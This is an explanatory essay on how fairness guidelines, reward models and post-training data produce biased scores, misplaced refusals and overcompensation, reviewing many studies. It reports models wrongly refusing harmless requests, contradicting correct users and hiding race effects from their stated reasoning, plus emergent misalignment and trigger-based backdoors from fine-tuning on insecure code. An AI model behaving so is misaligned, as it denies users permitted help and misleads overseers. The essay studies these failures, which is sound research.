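A rule against demeaning groups leads raters to reject insulting answers. An insult usually names its target, while many harmless answers to the same prompt name no group, so the name may appear more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones. Suppose that when only one answer in a pair names a certain group, raters reject the one that names it 70% of the time. A reward model that relied only on the name would learn to score that answer about 0.85 lower than the other, since ln(30/70) ≈ −0.85. A more capable model could learn to penalize the insult instead, but it would need examples in which raters prefer a respectful answer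 that names the group.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that fit this pattern. The researchers gave ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2.

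The top answers were unsurprising and included "love" and "freedom". The bottom of one small Gemma model's list included words for violence, slurs and profanity, but also "blacks". A small Llama model from the same developer gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code, but it scored "homosexuals" lower than nearly all of those fragments and lower than "jihadists".

These words are odd answers to the question, so we should expect fairly low scores. "Pathologist" was also near the bottom of the Gemma list, presumably for reasons other than prejudice. Some readers also find "blacks" and "homosexuals" disrespectful as nouns, which could explain part of the penalty. Swapping in "heterosexuals" or "whites" would give a better baseline.

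The researchers did have a human baseline for a more neutral phrase, "Black people". On the website EloEverything, visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher, and 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but 6,591st in the average ranking of the ten reward models. Sexual topics also ranked much lower in the models' ranking than in the human one. The site's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not, but a drop of more than 6,000 places is hard to explain by those differences alone.

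In a search for the worst answers of two or three tokens, one reward model gave very low scores to strings containing "Jews", whether the question was about the greatest thing ever or the worst thing ever. A reward model that had learned hostility to Jews should have scored the word high on the second question, so the low scores on both suggest that it had learned to avoid the word. This is only weak evidence, because the strings also contained fragments of code.

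Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minorities are over-represented in unsafe or rejected training examples. They did not test this conjecture by counting the words in the training data or retraining a reward model without the suspect examples, and they note that poor documentation makes such behaviour hard to trace. There is a precedent in hate-speech classifiers, some of which learned to flag words such as "Muslim" because those words appeared mostly in hateful posts in their training data.

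A one-word answer is also unlike normal use, and one name may have only a slight effect in a full paragraph. But training could magnify even a slight effect. Suppose two explanations of housing discrimination are otherwise equally good, but one names Black tenants and the other refers to "some people". If the name lowers the reward by 0.2 points, training with a β of 0.1 would raise the odds of the vague version over the specific one more than sevenfold. A rule meant to protect Black people would then make answers about discrimination against them less informative.

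### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has already absorbed associations from its training text, so the low scores may come from that text rather than from the raters. If the text often used a group's name in hostile or awkward ways, the reward model could have penalized the name before any rater made a choice.

Christian and colleagues' 2025 paper is of limited help in deciding between these explanations. They measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens, then tried to predict that similarity from four factors: whether the two models shared a base model, whether they shared a developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were on the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public test for reward models. The best-fitting regression kept only closeness on the leaderboard, with a coefficient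 of 0.69, and a shared base model, with a coefficient of 0.05. Together, these two factors explained 80% of the variation.

The regression found little effect of the base model, but with only ten reward models it can't separate that effect well from the effect of closeness on the leaderboard. Reward models near each other on the leaderboard tended to share a base model: the top three in the sample all came from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the next six all came from versions of Llama 3. Taken alone, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation.

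The researchers' later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), gives much stronger evidence of inheritance. It used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. When asked about the best thing ever, reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words before they were turned into reward models.

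The researchers then trained their own reward models from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, with the same preference pairs and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With about 77,000 pairs, it narrowed only during the first third of training. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. After that many pairs, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both of the others.

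These experiments show that two companies could give raters the same guideline, collect identical choices and still end up with reward models that have different values. In answers to the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked moral words about fairness and authority higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, the difference in fairness words was not statistically significant. These rankings don't show whether Llama-based models would lean towards equal treatment in a dispute and Gemma-based ones towards protecting the weaker party, because ranking the word "fairness" highly is not the same as applying a standard of fairness.

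The base model can influence the assistant twice, because the optimum formula contains both the reward and the starting probabilities. If a base model favours tenants 60 to 40 and a reward model built from it has the same lean, then even with β at 1 the two leans multiply to odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance of favouring tenants. The penalty for moving away from the starting model can't correct this, because it preserves that model's lean.

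These findings don't show where the low scores for minorities came from, because the later experiments tracked agency and communion instead. Researchers could use the same method to look for the source. If the penalty comes from the base model, it should be present at the start of reward training and then fade or persist. If it comes from rejected examples, it should grow during training, and grow less when the developer adds winning answers that name the group respectfully. Both causes could well contribute.

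### Building a fairness constraint into the reward

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, try to correct the reward model while it is learning. An ordinary reward model minimises its error in predicting people's choices. Their method, FARO, adds a penalty when its predictions differ too much between demographic groups, and the weight of the penalty rises for as long as the difference exceeds a chosen tolerance. The developer can pick one of three constraints:

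- Demographic parity requires the reward model to give the preferred answer the same average probability in every group.
- Equalized odds makes the same comparison separately for the pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and those it gets wrong.
- Counterfactual fairness makes it within each level of a trait that is allowed to matter, such as age. Despite the name, it doesn't involve swapping the group in a prompt.

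The researchers trained reward models on PRISM, a set of preferences grouped by demographic traits, and tested them on BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes that Huang and colleagues also used. The table gives the bias score for questions that can't be answered from the text. A score of 0 means no lean towards or against stereotypes.

| Model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
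|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in every case, and by more than half for Gemma under demographic parity. Accuracy on these questions changed by at most about a point for Gemma and Qwen, and rose by 2 to 4 points for Phi-3-Mini. On questions that the text does answer, Gemma had leaned very slightly against stereotypes, with a score of −0.81. Demographic parity moved that score to −1.01, a tiny step further from zero and towards overcompensation.

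In a second test, FARO reward models picked the best of ten answers to prompts that mention people from many groups. For Gemma, the chosen answers were between 19% and 46% as toxic as unselected answers, compared with 71% for the baseline. For the other two models, the benefit was small.

The BBQ results compare FARO with the original language models. An ordinary reward model trained on PRISM would have been a more informative comparison, because some of the improvement may come from the new preference data rather than the constraint. The reward models only scored or selected answers in these tests, so the results don't show how an assistant trained on the new rewards would behave.

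For that step, Choi and colleagues rely on proofs. They prove that an assistant trained on the fair reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small margin of error. They also prove that the unfairness training adds to the starting model's is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the trained and starting models. When training moves the assistant from 50% to 60% on the tenant's side, that limit is 0.2. When it moves the assistant from 50% to 98%, the limit is 1.1, which has no effect because the gap between two groups' probabilities can't exceed 1.

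The constraints would also miss a tilt that all the groups share, because they only compare how well the reward model predicts preferences in different groups. If 60% of men and 60% of women preferred the answer that sided with the tenant, the reward model could satisfy demographic parity between them and still give the tenant's side its extra 0.405.

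## How lessons from labelled cases spread to other cases

Raters judge a limited number of answers, but the model must answer many prompts that no rater has seen. Training examples show that a behaviour should occur but seldom show where it should stop. Suppose that in every deposit dispute in a dataset, a poor tenant asks about a rich landlord, and raters always prefer the answer that sides with the tenant. The model could learn to favour tenants, poorer people, or whoever is asking. All three rules fit the data, so only the model's answers to new cases would show which one it had learned.

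None of the experiments in this section tests a fairness guideline. Most involve refusals, false facts or computer code, and most train models on example answers instead of raters' choices between two answers. They show how lessons can spread, but any conclusion about fairness drawn from them is an inference.

### Searching for misplaced behaviour

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace many odd model failures to the way developers assemble training data. The data comes in chunks, each made for a purpose such as coding or refusing harmful requests. Each chunk also has accidental features, such as a typical phrasing, and these can come to influence how the model behaves. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It answered no in all 20 attempts at "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but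 in none of the 20 attempts at "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

Murray and colleagues built a search program, SURF, to find such failures. It needs no access to a model's inner workings or training data.

1. A researcher describes the failure to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. SURF draws up to five attributes from a long list, for example "The query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
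3. The model under test answers, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 are meant to be unmistakable failures.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and adds up the scores for each attribute. An attribute found in two kept prompts that scored 90 and 80 gets a weight of 170, so the next round uses it twice as often as one with a weight of 85.
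5. The search repeats for up to about 20 rounds, usually with 15 searches running in parallel.

The table gives the percentage of 75 final outputs that showed the failure, for leading models of late 2025 and for Tülu 3.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
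| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These figures show how well a search for wrongful refusals succeeded, not how often the models err in ordinary use. A figure of 100 means that the search ended with 75 wrongful refusals. A low figure may mean that the model rarely fails or that the search went badly. Tülu 3 may also look worse than it should, because the list of attributes came from its training data.

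The failures were repeatable, however. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, but it dropped sharply for Claude models when the researchers added Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation.

Some of the refusals involved sensitive subjects. GPT-5.1 refused a genuine educational request about the Holocaust, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected a routine programming task as dangerous, apparently because the task mentioned invoices and vouchers. The companies keep these models' training data secret, so outsiders can't check which examples caused these refusals.

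### Rejecting true facts

Ai2, the institute that developed Tülu 3, published the model's training data, so Murray and colleagues could look for the causes of failures with a second tool, TURF. A language model first writes ten short phrases describing each training prompt and ten describing each answer, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. For a given failure, TURF identifies the feature that made the answer a failure, finds the 1,000 answer descriptions in the training data most similar to that feature, and counts the kinds of prompt those answers responded to.

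Tülu 3 tended to write unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 belonged to prompts with formal and elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

A lesson can spread to other cases after only a few examples. Only 220 of some 940,000 prompts taught Tülu 3 that Ai2 had made it, yet it sometimes said that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. After several examples of refusing to give technical details of the iPhone 13, it refused many kinds of harmless questions about that phone. A model could likewise learn to refuse harmless questions that mention a group if most of the examples that mention the group are refusals.

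TURF finds correlations, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models to test one possible cause. Tülu 3's training data included about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users. About 250 of these were questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", paired with the correct reply that he did not. The finished model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

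The retrained models' training data varied in the number of these false inventions and the number of true ones with a straightforward answer. Models trained on more false inventions rejected true facts more often. Adding true inventions or removing false ones reduced the problem. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims, so the improvement did little harm. Leaving out the other lessons in pushing back also made models reject true facts less often, which suggests that related chunks reinforce each other.

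In the deposit example, a dispute in which the landlord is right corresponds to a true invention. If the cases include only wronged tenants, the labels won't teach the model that tenants are sometimes wrong, even if the raters apply their guideline perfectly.

Later training doesn't reliably repair such mistakes. In the examples Murray and colleagues followed, DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the learned associations and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The associations also appeared in Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

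### What marks the boundary

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, deliberately linked a word to refusal in a model's training data. They started with 256 harmful requests, each with an example answer that explained the danger without a stock refusal phrase. They then added such a phrase only to the answers for the roughly 51 requests that contained one chosen word. After training, they tested the model on 50 harmless questions containing that word.

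When refusals were tied to the word "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. It stayed at 88% to 90% in models whose refusals were tied to other words. For "money", only 6 points of the drop, or three questions, were specific to the word. The share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in models whose refusals were tied to other words.

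The reasons in an example answer matter too. With one small Llama model, Kim and Kim compared explanations that named the problem, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", with vaguer ones about "this kind of behavior". The model trained on specific reasons answered 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, compared with 66% when trained on vague reasons and 39% when trained on a stock refusal followed by a reason. All three versions answered 5% or less of the harmful requests in two tests. If the same holds for ratings, a fairness guideline should favour answers that say what is unfair about a request over answers that only decline it.

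Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how far refusal spreads from the original examples. They removed the harmful part of harmful training requests. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model with its safeguards removed refused 4% of these harmless requests. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions, it refused 71%. When the researchers reworded the harmless requests to be less and less like the originals, the model refused 71%, 64% and then 45% of them.

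This seems to be a matter of degree rather than a response triggered by one word. It also suggests which counterexamples to use. Training with 248 harmless requests built from the leftovers worked much better than training with about 22,000 general ones. The model's refusals on school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse on one test rose from 1.4% to 8%. For fairness, the corresponding examples would be close to the contested cases, such as a respectful answer that names a group, or a dispute that the weaker party deserves to lose.

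### A warthog and religious groups

A lesson can also spread to subjects that share no obvious wording with it. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such effects inside the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to certain kinds of text. From 75 features they built a simple formula for the model's tendency to refuse:

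predicted log-probability of "I can't" = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₇₅*x*₇₅

Here *x* is how active a feature is on a prompt, and *w* is its weight. The higher the weight, the more strongly the formula links the feature with refusal. Habibi and colleagues simulated one small training step on each of 200 examples and calculated how each step would change the weights by altering the features' activity and the probability of "I can't".

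One example paired the prompt "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" with a refusal. It raised the weight of a feature for violent or sadistic scenes by 0.30, as one would expect. It also raised the weight of a feature for requests about religious and ethnic groups by 0.53, and the weight of a feature for demeaning requests about protected groups by 0.20. The weight of a feature for copyright requests fell by 0.13, towards compliance. The shift in the violence feature was the most unusual, at 2.9 standard deviations from the average effect of the 200 examples on that feature. The shift in the feature for religious and ethnic groups was 2.0 standard deviations from its average.

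Part of this spread may come from the method. The researchers started every refusal in the training examples with "I can't provide this", then measured the probability of "I can't", so any refusal example could raise the score across many subjects. All 200 examples pushed the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal, though the warthog example did so unusually strongly. The formula is also only a rough guide to the model's behaviour. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome.

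The experiment suggests that developers can't assume a rating about one kind of harm affects only that kind, so someone tracing an unfair refusal might have to look well beyond the fairness data. It did not show that a labelled case about a warthog made the model refuse a harmless question about religion. The model had been too willing to answer requests for religious stereotypes, so some movement towards refusal may have been an improvement.

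### From a narrow task to a broad character

A striking example of this spread is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and others, 2025) reported the effect, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) extended the work. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. The model then sometimes gave vicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband.

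On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The rate depends on the questions, and was only 6% for the fine-tuned GPT-4o on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

In a control experiment, users asked for the flawed code, for example for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad effect largely disappeared. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intention matters more than the content of its answers. The same code suggests malice only when the assistant slips the flaws in without being asked.

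Studies of models' internal activity support this idea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature that mediates the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a set of internal directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that existed before the harmful training. Blocking those directions throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

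*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people, and instead emphasizes how similarly the model processes the training data and the new prompts. Some evidence fits that account. When Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, misalignment was strongest on questions formatted like the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment spread unevenly across questions, and that the model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted where it would appear.

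The two explanations are compatible. The result of blocking the persona directions is strong evidence that the effect depends on something broader than wording, but a prompt's format could still influence whether the "persona" appears. In the 2025 work, models trained to write insecure code only after a trigger became misaligned only when the trigger was present.

These experiments don't show whether a well-meant habit, such as one taught by a fairness guideline, would spread as widely as a malicious one. In the toy experiment, models generalized from a preference for certain cheeses to a broader value, which suggests that benign lessons can spread too, but those models had already been trained on documents that supplied the broader value.

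The amount of data may also matter. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that one group had to make at least 75% of the insecure-code data harmful to produce the effect, and that a small amount of further training on good examples notably reduced it. Tülu 3, by contrast, learned its false claims about Ai2 from 220 prompts in 940,000. The experiments are very different, but they suggest that a fairness clause affecting a small part of the data is more likely to teach a model a behaviour with a narrow trigger than to give it a new character.

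### Harmless prompts that name a group

Refusals provide some evidence about triggers of this kind. XSTest (2023), an early test for them, has 250 harmless prompts. *DART* (2026) cites its finding that words like "kill" and "bomb" caused refusals in innocent contexts. Llama 2, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on XSTest and three other benchmarks. On harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% overall. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

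Larger models did much better. Llama-3.3-70B refused 2.0% of the harmless ToxiGen prompts, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 0.6%. Both refused almost none of the prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Newer models may well have improved further, but the audit covers only older open models. ToxiGen also has no prompts about white people, men or Christians, so these figures can't be compared with refusal rates for those groups, as they could be in a swap test.

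Models may also refuse more or less often depending on which group users say they belong to. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked models to complete sentences for a user who described himself as a white, Black or Singaporean man. Changing "White" to "Black" raised the refusal rate of Google's Gemma-3-12B by 7.5 percentage points, while "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8. The gap almost vanished when the request had features of African American English but didn't state the user's race. Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused.

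That pattern fits a trigger better than a general concern for Black users, since a model with that concern might also respond to dialect. But the dialect appeared in only one sentence, and Gemma may not have inferred anything from it. About 98% of the 1,743 cases counted as refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Only 38 were explicit refusals, most often for the user who said he was white.

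Asking a model to answer as a member of a group can also cause refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models wrongly refused an average of 14.68% of such requests, in tasks that included judging politeness and offensiveness. For a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused about 40% of the time. This variation suggests that naming the group is not enough to cause refusals, and that differences in the models' training probably matter.

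A model can apply a lesson about equality too broadly without refusing to answer, so a test that counts only refusals would not detect the error. *DART* describes "false equality", in which a model answers the question but denies a legitimate difference between groups.

### Surface cue or character

Suppose a company tells raters to be fair to people at a disadvantage, and the resulting model usually sides with tenants. The model may have learned to give a protective answer whenever it sees a surface cue, such as the word "tenant" or a group's name. Or it may have adopted the character of someone who protects the weaker party, whatever the parties are called. Either would lead to similar answers in ordinary deposit disputes, because the tenant is usually the weaker party. The prompts in the table separate the word from the imbalance of power, so they can be used to test which explanation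 is right. The last column shows what a model would do if it had learned to hold both sides to the same standard.

| Prompt | Surface cue | Protective character | One standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant and a property company disagree about $600 for repainting | Sides with the tenant | Sides with the tenant | Asks for evidence |
| A supermarket chain is the tenant of a retired widow, and they disagree about a repair bill | Sides with the chain | Sides with the widow | Asks for evidence |
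| A freelance designer says a large client owes her for extra work | No particular lean | Sides with the designer | Asks for evidence |
| A programmer asks how to delete a tenant from a shared database, where "tenant" means a customer account | Hesitates or adds a warning | Explains how | Explains how |

To test whether a model is reacting to the names of groups, a tester could adapt XSTest, which includes 25 prompts about real kinds of discrimination against invented groups and 25 about nonsensical discrimination against real groups. A model that reacts to names should be more cautious when the groups are real, while a model with a protective character should be more concerned when the discrimination is real, even if the groups are invented.

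Gradual rewording, as in the experiment by Xue and colleagues, would also test whether the lean depends on general similarity to the training cases, which falls between dependence on a single word and a trait of the model's character. The tester could replace "tenant" with "renter", then with "the person living there", and finally move the dispute to a hotel or a car-hire firm, keeping the imbalance of power the same throughout. A lean that vanishes with the first change suggests that the model was responding to the word "tenant". A slow decline suggests that general similarity matters, and a lean that survives every change suggests that it is part of the model's character.

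A model could also have both, and act protectively only when a familiar word or format triggers that character. To check, the tester would have to vary the word "tenant" and the balance of power independently, with many disputes of each kind. If the model favours the weaker party much more strongly when the word is present, neither hypothesis explains this alone.

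## Side-taking and overcompensation measured in AI models

Researchers have run some of their largest swap tests on hiring. They borrowed the method from economists, who sent employers fictitious applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites an early experiment in Boston and Chicago, where employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 3.2 percentage points more often. In a later experiment at 108 large American firms, the gap was 1.6 points. Researchers can therefore compare an AI model's gap with the gap among human employers as well as with zero.

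### The same application under two names

Gao and colleagues ran this test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but their names differed by race. The researchers gave the model one applicant at a time, and it answered only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. In a second test, the names differed by sex instead. The table gives the gaps for five of the models in percentage points.

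| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | 0.03 for women (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 for Black names (not significant) | 0.11 for men (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured white or male applicants. The later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black or female applicants. The largest gaps were 3.01 points in favour of Black names in Llama-3.1-8B and 5.80 points in favour of women in Claude 3 Haiku.

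Gao and colleagues judge the models by equal treatment and count a gap in either direction as a failure. Measured against that standard, Llama-3.1-8B's gap is nearly twice as large as the one found among human employers and runs in the opposite direction. Someone who wants AI screening to make up for discrimination elsewhere in the labour market might accept some gap in that direction.

The average also doesn't show how often a name changed the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in about 15% of pairs. The published counts imply that the Black-named applicant won about 60% of those pairs and the white-named applicant about 40%. So even a model with no average gap could treat many individuals differently because of their names.

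Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training probably reversed the lean and then, as methods matured, brought it closer to zero. OpenAI's models fit that account, but Qwen3.5-397B, one of the newer models in the test, still favoured Black names by 1.04 points. The models also differ in their base models and training data, and the test includes only one model from 2023. The test doesn't show which part of training produced the lean.

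### When the prompt becomes realistic

The reversal may have started earlier. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin et al., 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. In some settings, the model favoured women and people who weren't white, and disadvantaged people over 60. Telling the model not to let demographics influence its decision removed much of the difference.

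Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions can stop working when the prompt resembles real recruitment. They gave models real CVs with different names and one of four warnings against discrimination. In simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11.

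Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Its size depended on details a recruiter might consider unimportant. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the measurable racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing names may not eliminate the bias, because models also favoured applicants who mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black university over those who mentioned one at a mostly white university.

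Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it would not have revealed their effect on the decision.

They also tested whether the models were following the apparent wishes of Meta, whose description of its culture praises diversity. When the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity, gaps of a similar size remained. The warnings against discrimination are another possible cause, since a model might overreact to them. The main results average over four such warnings, so they don't show what the models would have done without one. Gao and colleagues used no warning and mostly found a lean in the same direction, which suggests that a warning isn't necessary to produce the lean, though it may add to it.

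Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' internal activity. They took the average activity for Black and white applicants and drew a line between the two averages, and did the same for men and women. While a model read an application, they shifted its activity along each line to the midpoint. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The result is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race and sex drove the decisions, but it does not show how training had linked that representation to a "yes".

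### Choosing between two candidates

A test can also make the model choose between two applicants. In Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), 22 models compared pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. According to the summary in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), nearly all the models preferred women across 70 professions. But the Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* notes that the models came closer to parity when they rated the CVs one at a time.

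Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose it very slightly prefers a woman's name. It may give two otherwise equal CVs 8 out of 10 when it rates them separately, but if it has to choose between them, the slight preference can decide every case. A forced choice is therefore better at detecting a slight preference, while separate ratings better show what happens when an employer scores applicants one by one. The order of the CVs also affected the choice, so a tester has to present each pair in both orders.

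Studies differ on the direction of bias, particularly on race. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a randomised experiment in which five leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit in which a search tool favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. The tool used a language model to match CVs to jobs by turning both into numbers, rather than asking the model for a decision.

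The direction of a model's gender bias can depend on the outcome measured. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, yet recommended lower pay for her. The Register's *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025) reports on models that favoured men and steered equally qualified women towards lower-paid roles. A developer who corrected only the hiring decisions might make one of the gaps, in hiring or in pay, worse.

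### Google's image generator

The best-known case of overcompensation involved pictures. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users posted historically absurd results, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the failure in a post entitled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.*

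According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that these two faults led it to "overcompensate in some cases, and be over-conservative in others".

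This resembles the failures with refusals and true facts, in which models learned a behaviour but not its limits. The historical record provides a baseline for German soldiers in 1943, but Google would have had to choose one for football players, such as the players in the user's country, the world's population or equal numbers from every group.

The case is limited evidence about rater guidelines, because Raghavan didn't mention raters and "tuning" could mean training on their choices, selecting example images or adding instructions to the user's prompt. If raters were following a guideline to prefer varied sets of people, it needed examples in which the less varied set was right. But an added instruction could have produced the same pictures without any rater making a mistake.

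Text models can make a similar error by treating groups alike when a difference matters. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues tested this with about 16,000 questions, some about laws that distinguish between groups, such as the American military draft, which applies only to men. They found that methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences. A model that always gave both groups the same answer would do badly on these questions, although it would pass a simple swap test.

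### Exchange rates between lives

Another line of research measures whom a model values more. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then used the choices to calculate a utility, or numerical value, for each outcome. These utilities can be used to derive an exchange rate between lives. Hypothetically, if a model is indifferent between saving 10 people from country A and 15 from country B, it values a life in A 1.5 times as much as one in B. The natural baseline is 1, since few people would defend any other rate when only the people's countries are known.

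These exchange rates vary with the setting in which a model is supposedly working. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeated the measurement in different settings and found that the rates changed much more than the overall ranking of 50 outcomes, which had an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. A rate of 1.5 in one setting could therefore be 3.7 in another, or 0.6, which would put country B ahead. Rates involving human life were among the least stable. The plain prompt used in earlier studies was one of the most unusual settings, so it is a poor guide to what a model does in others.

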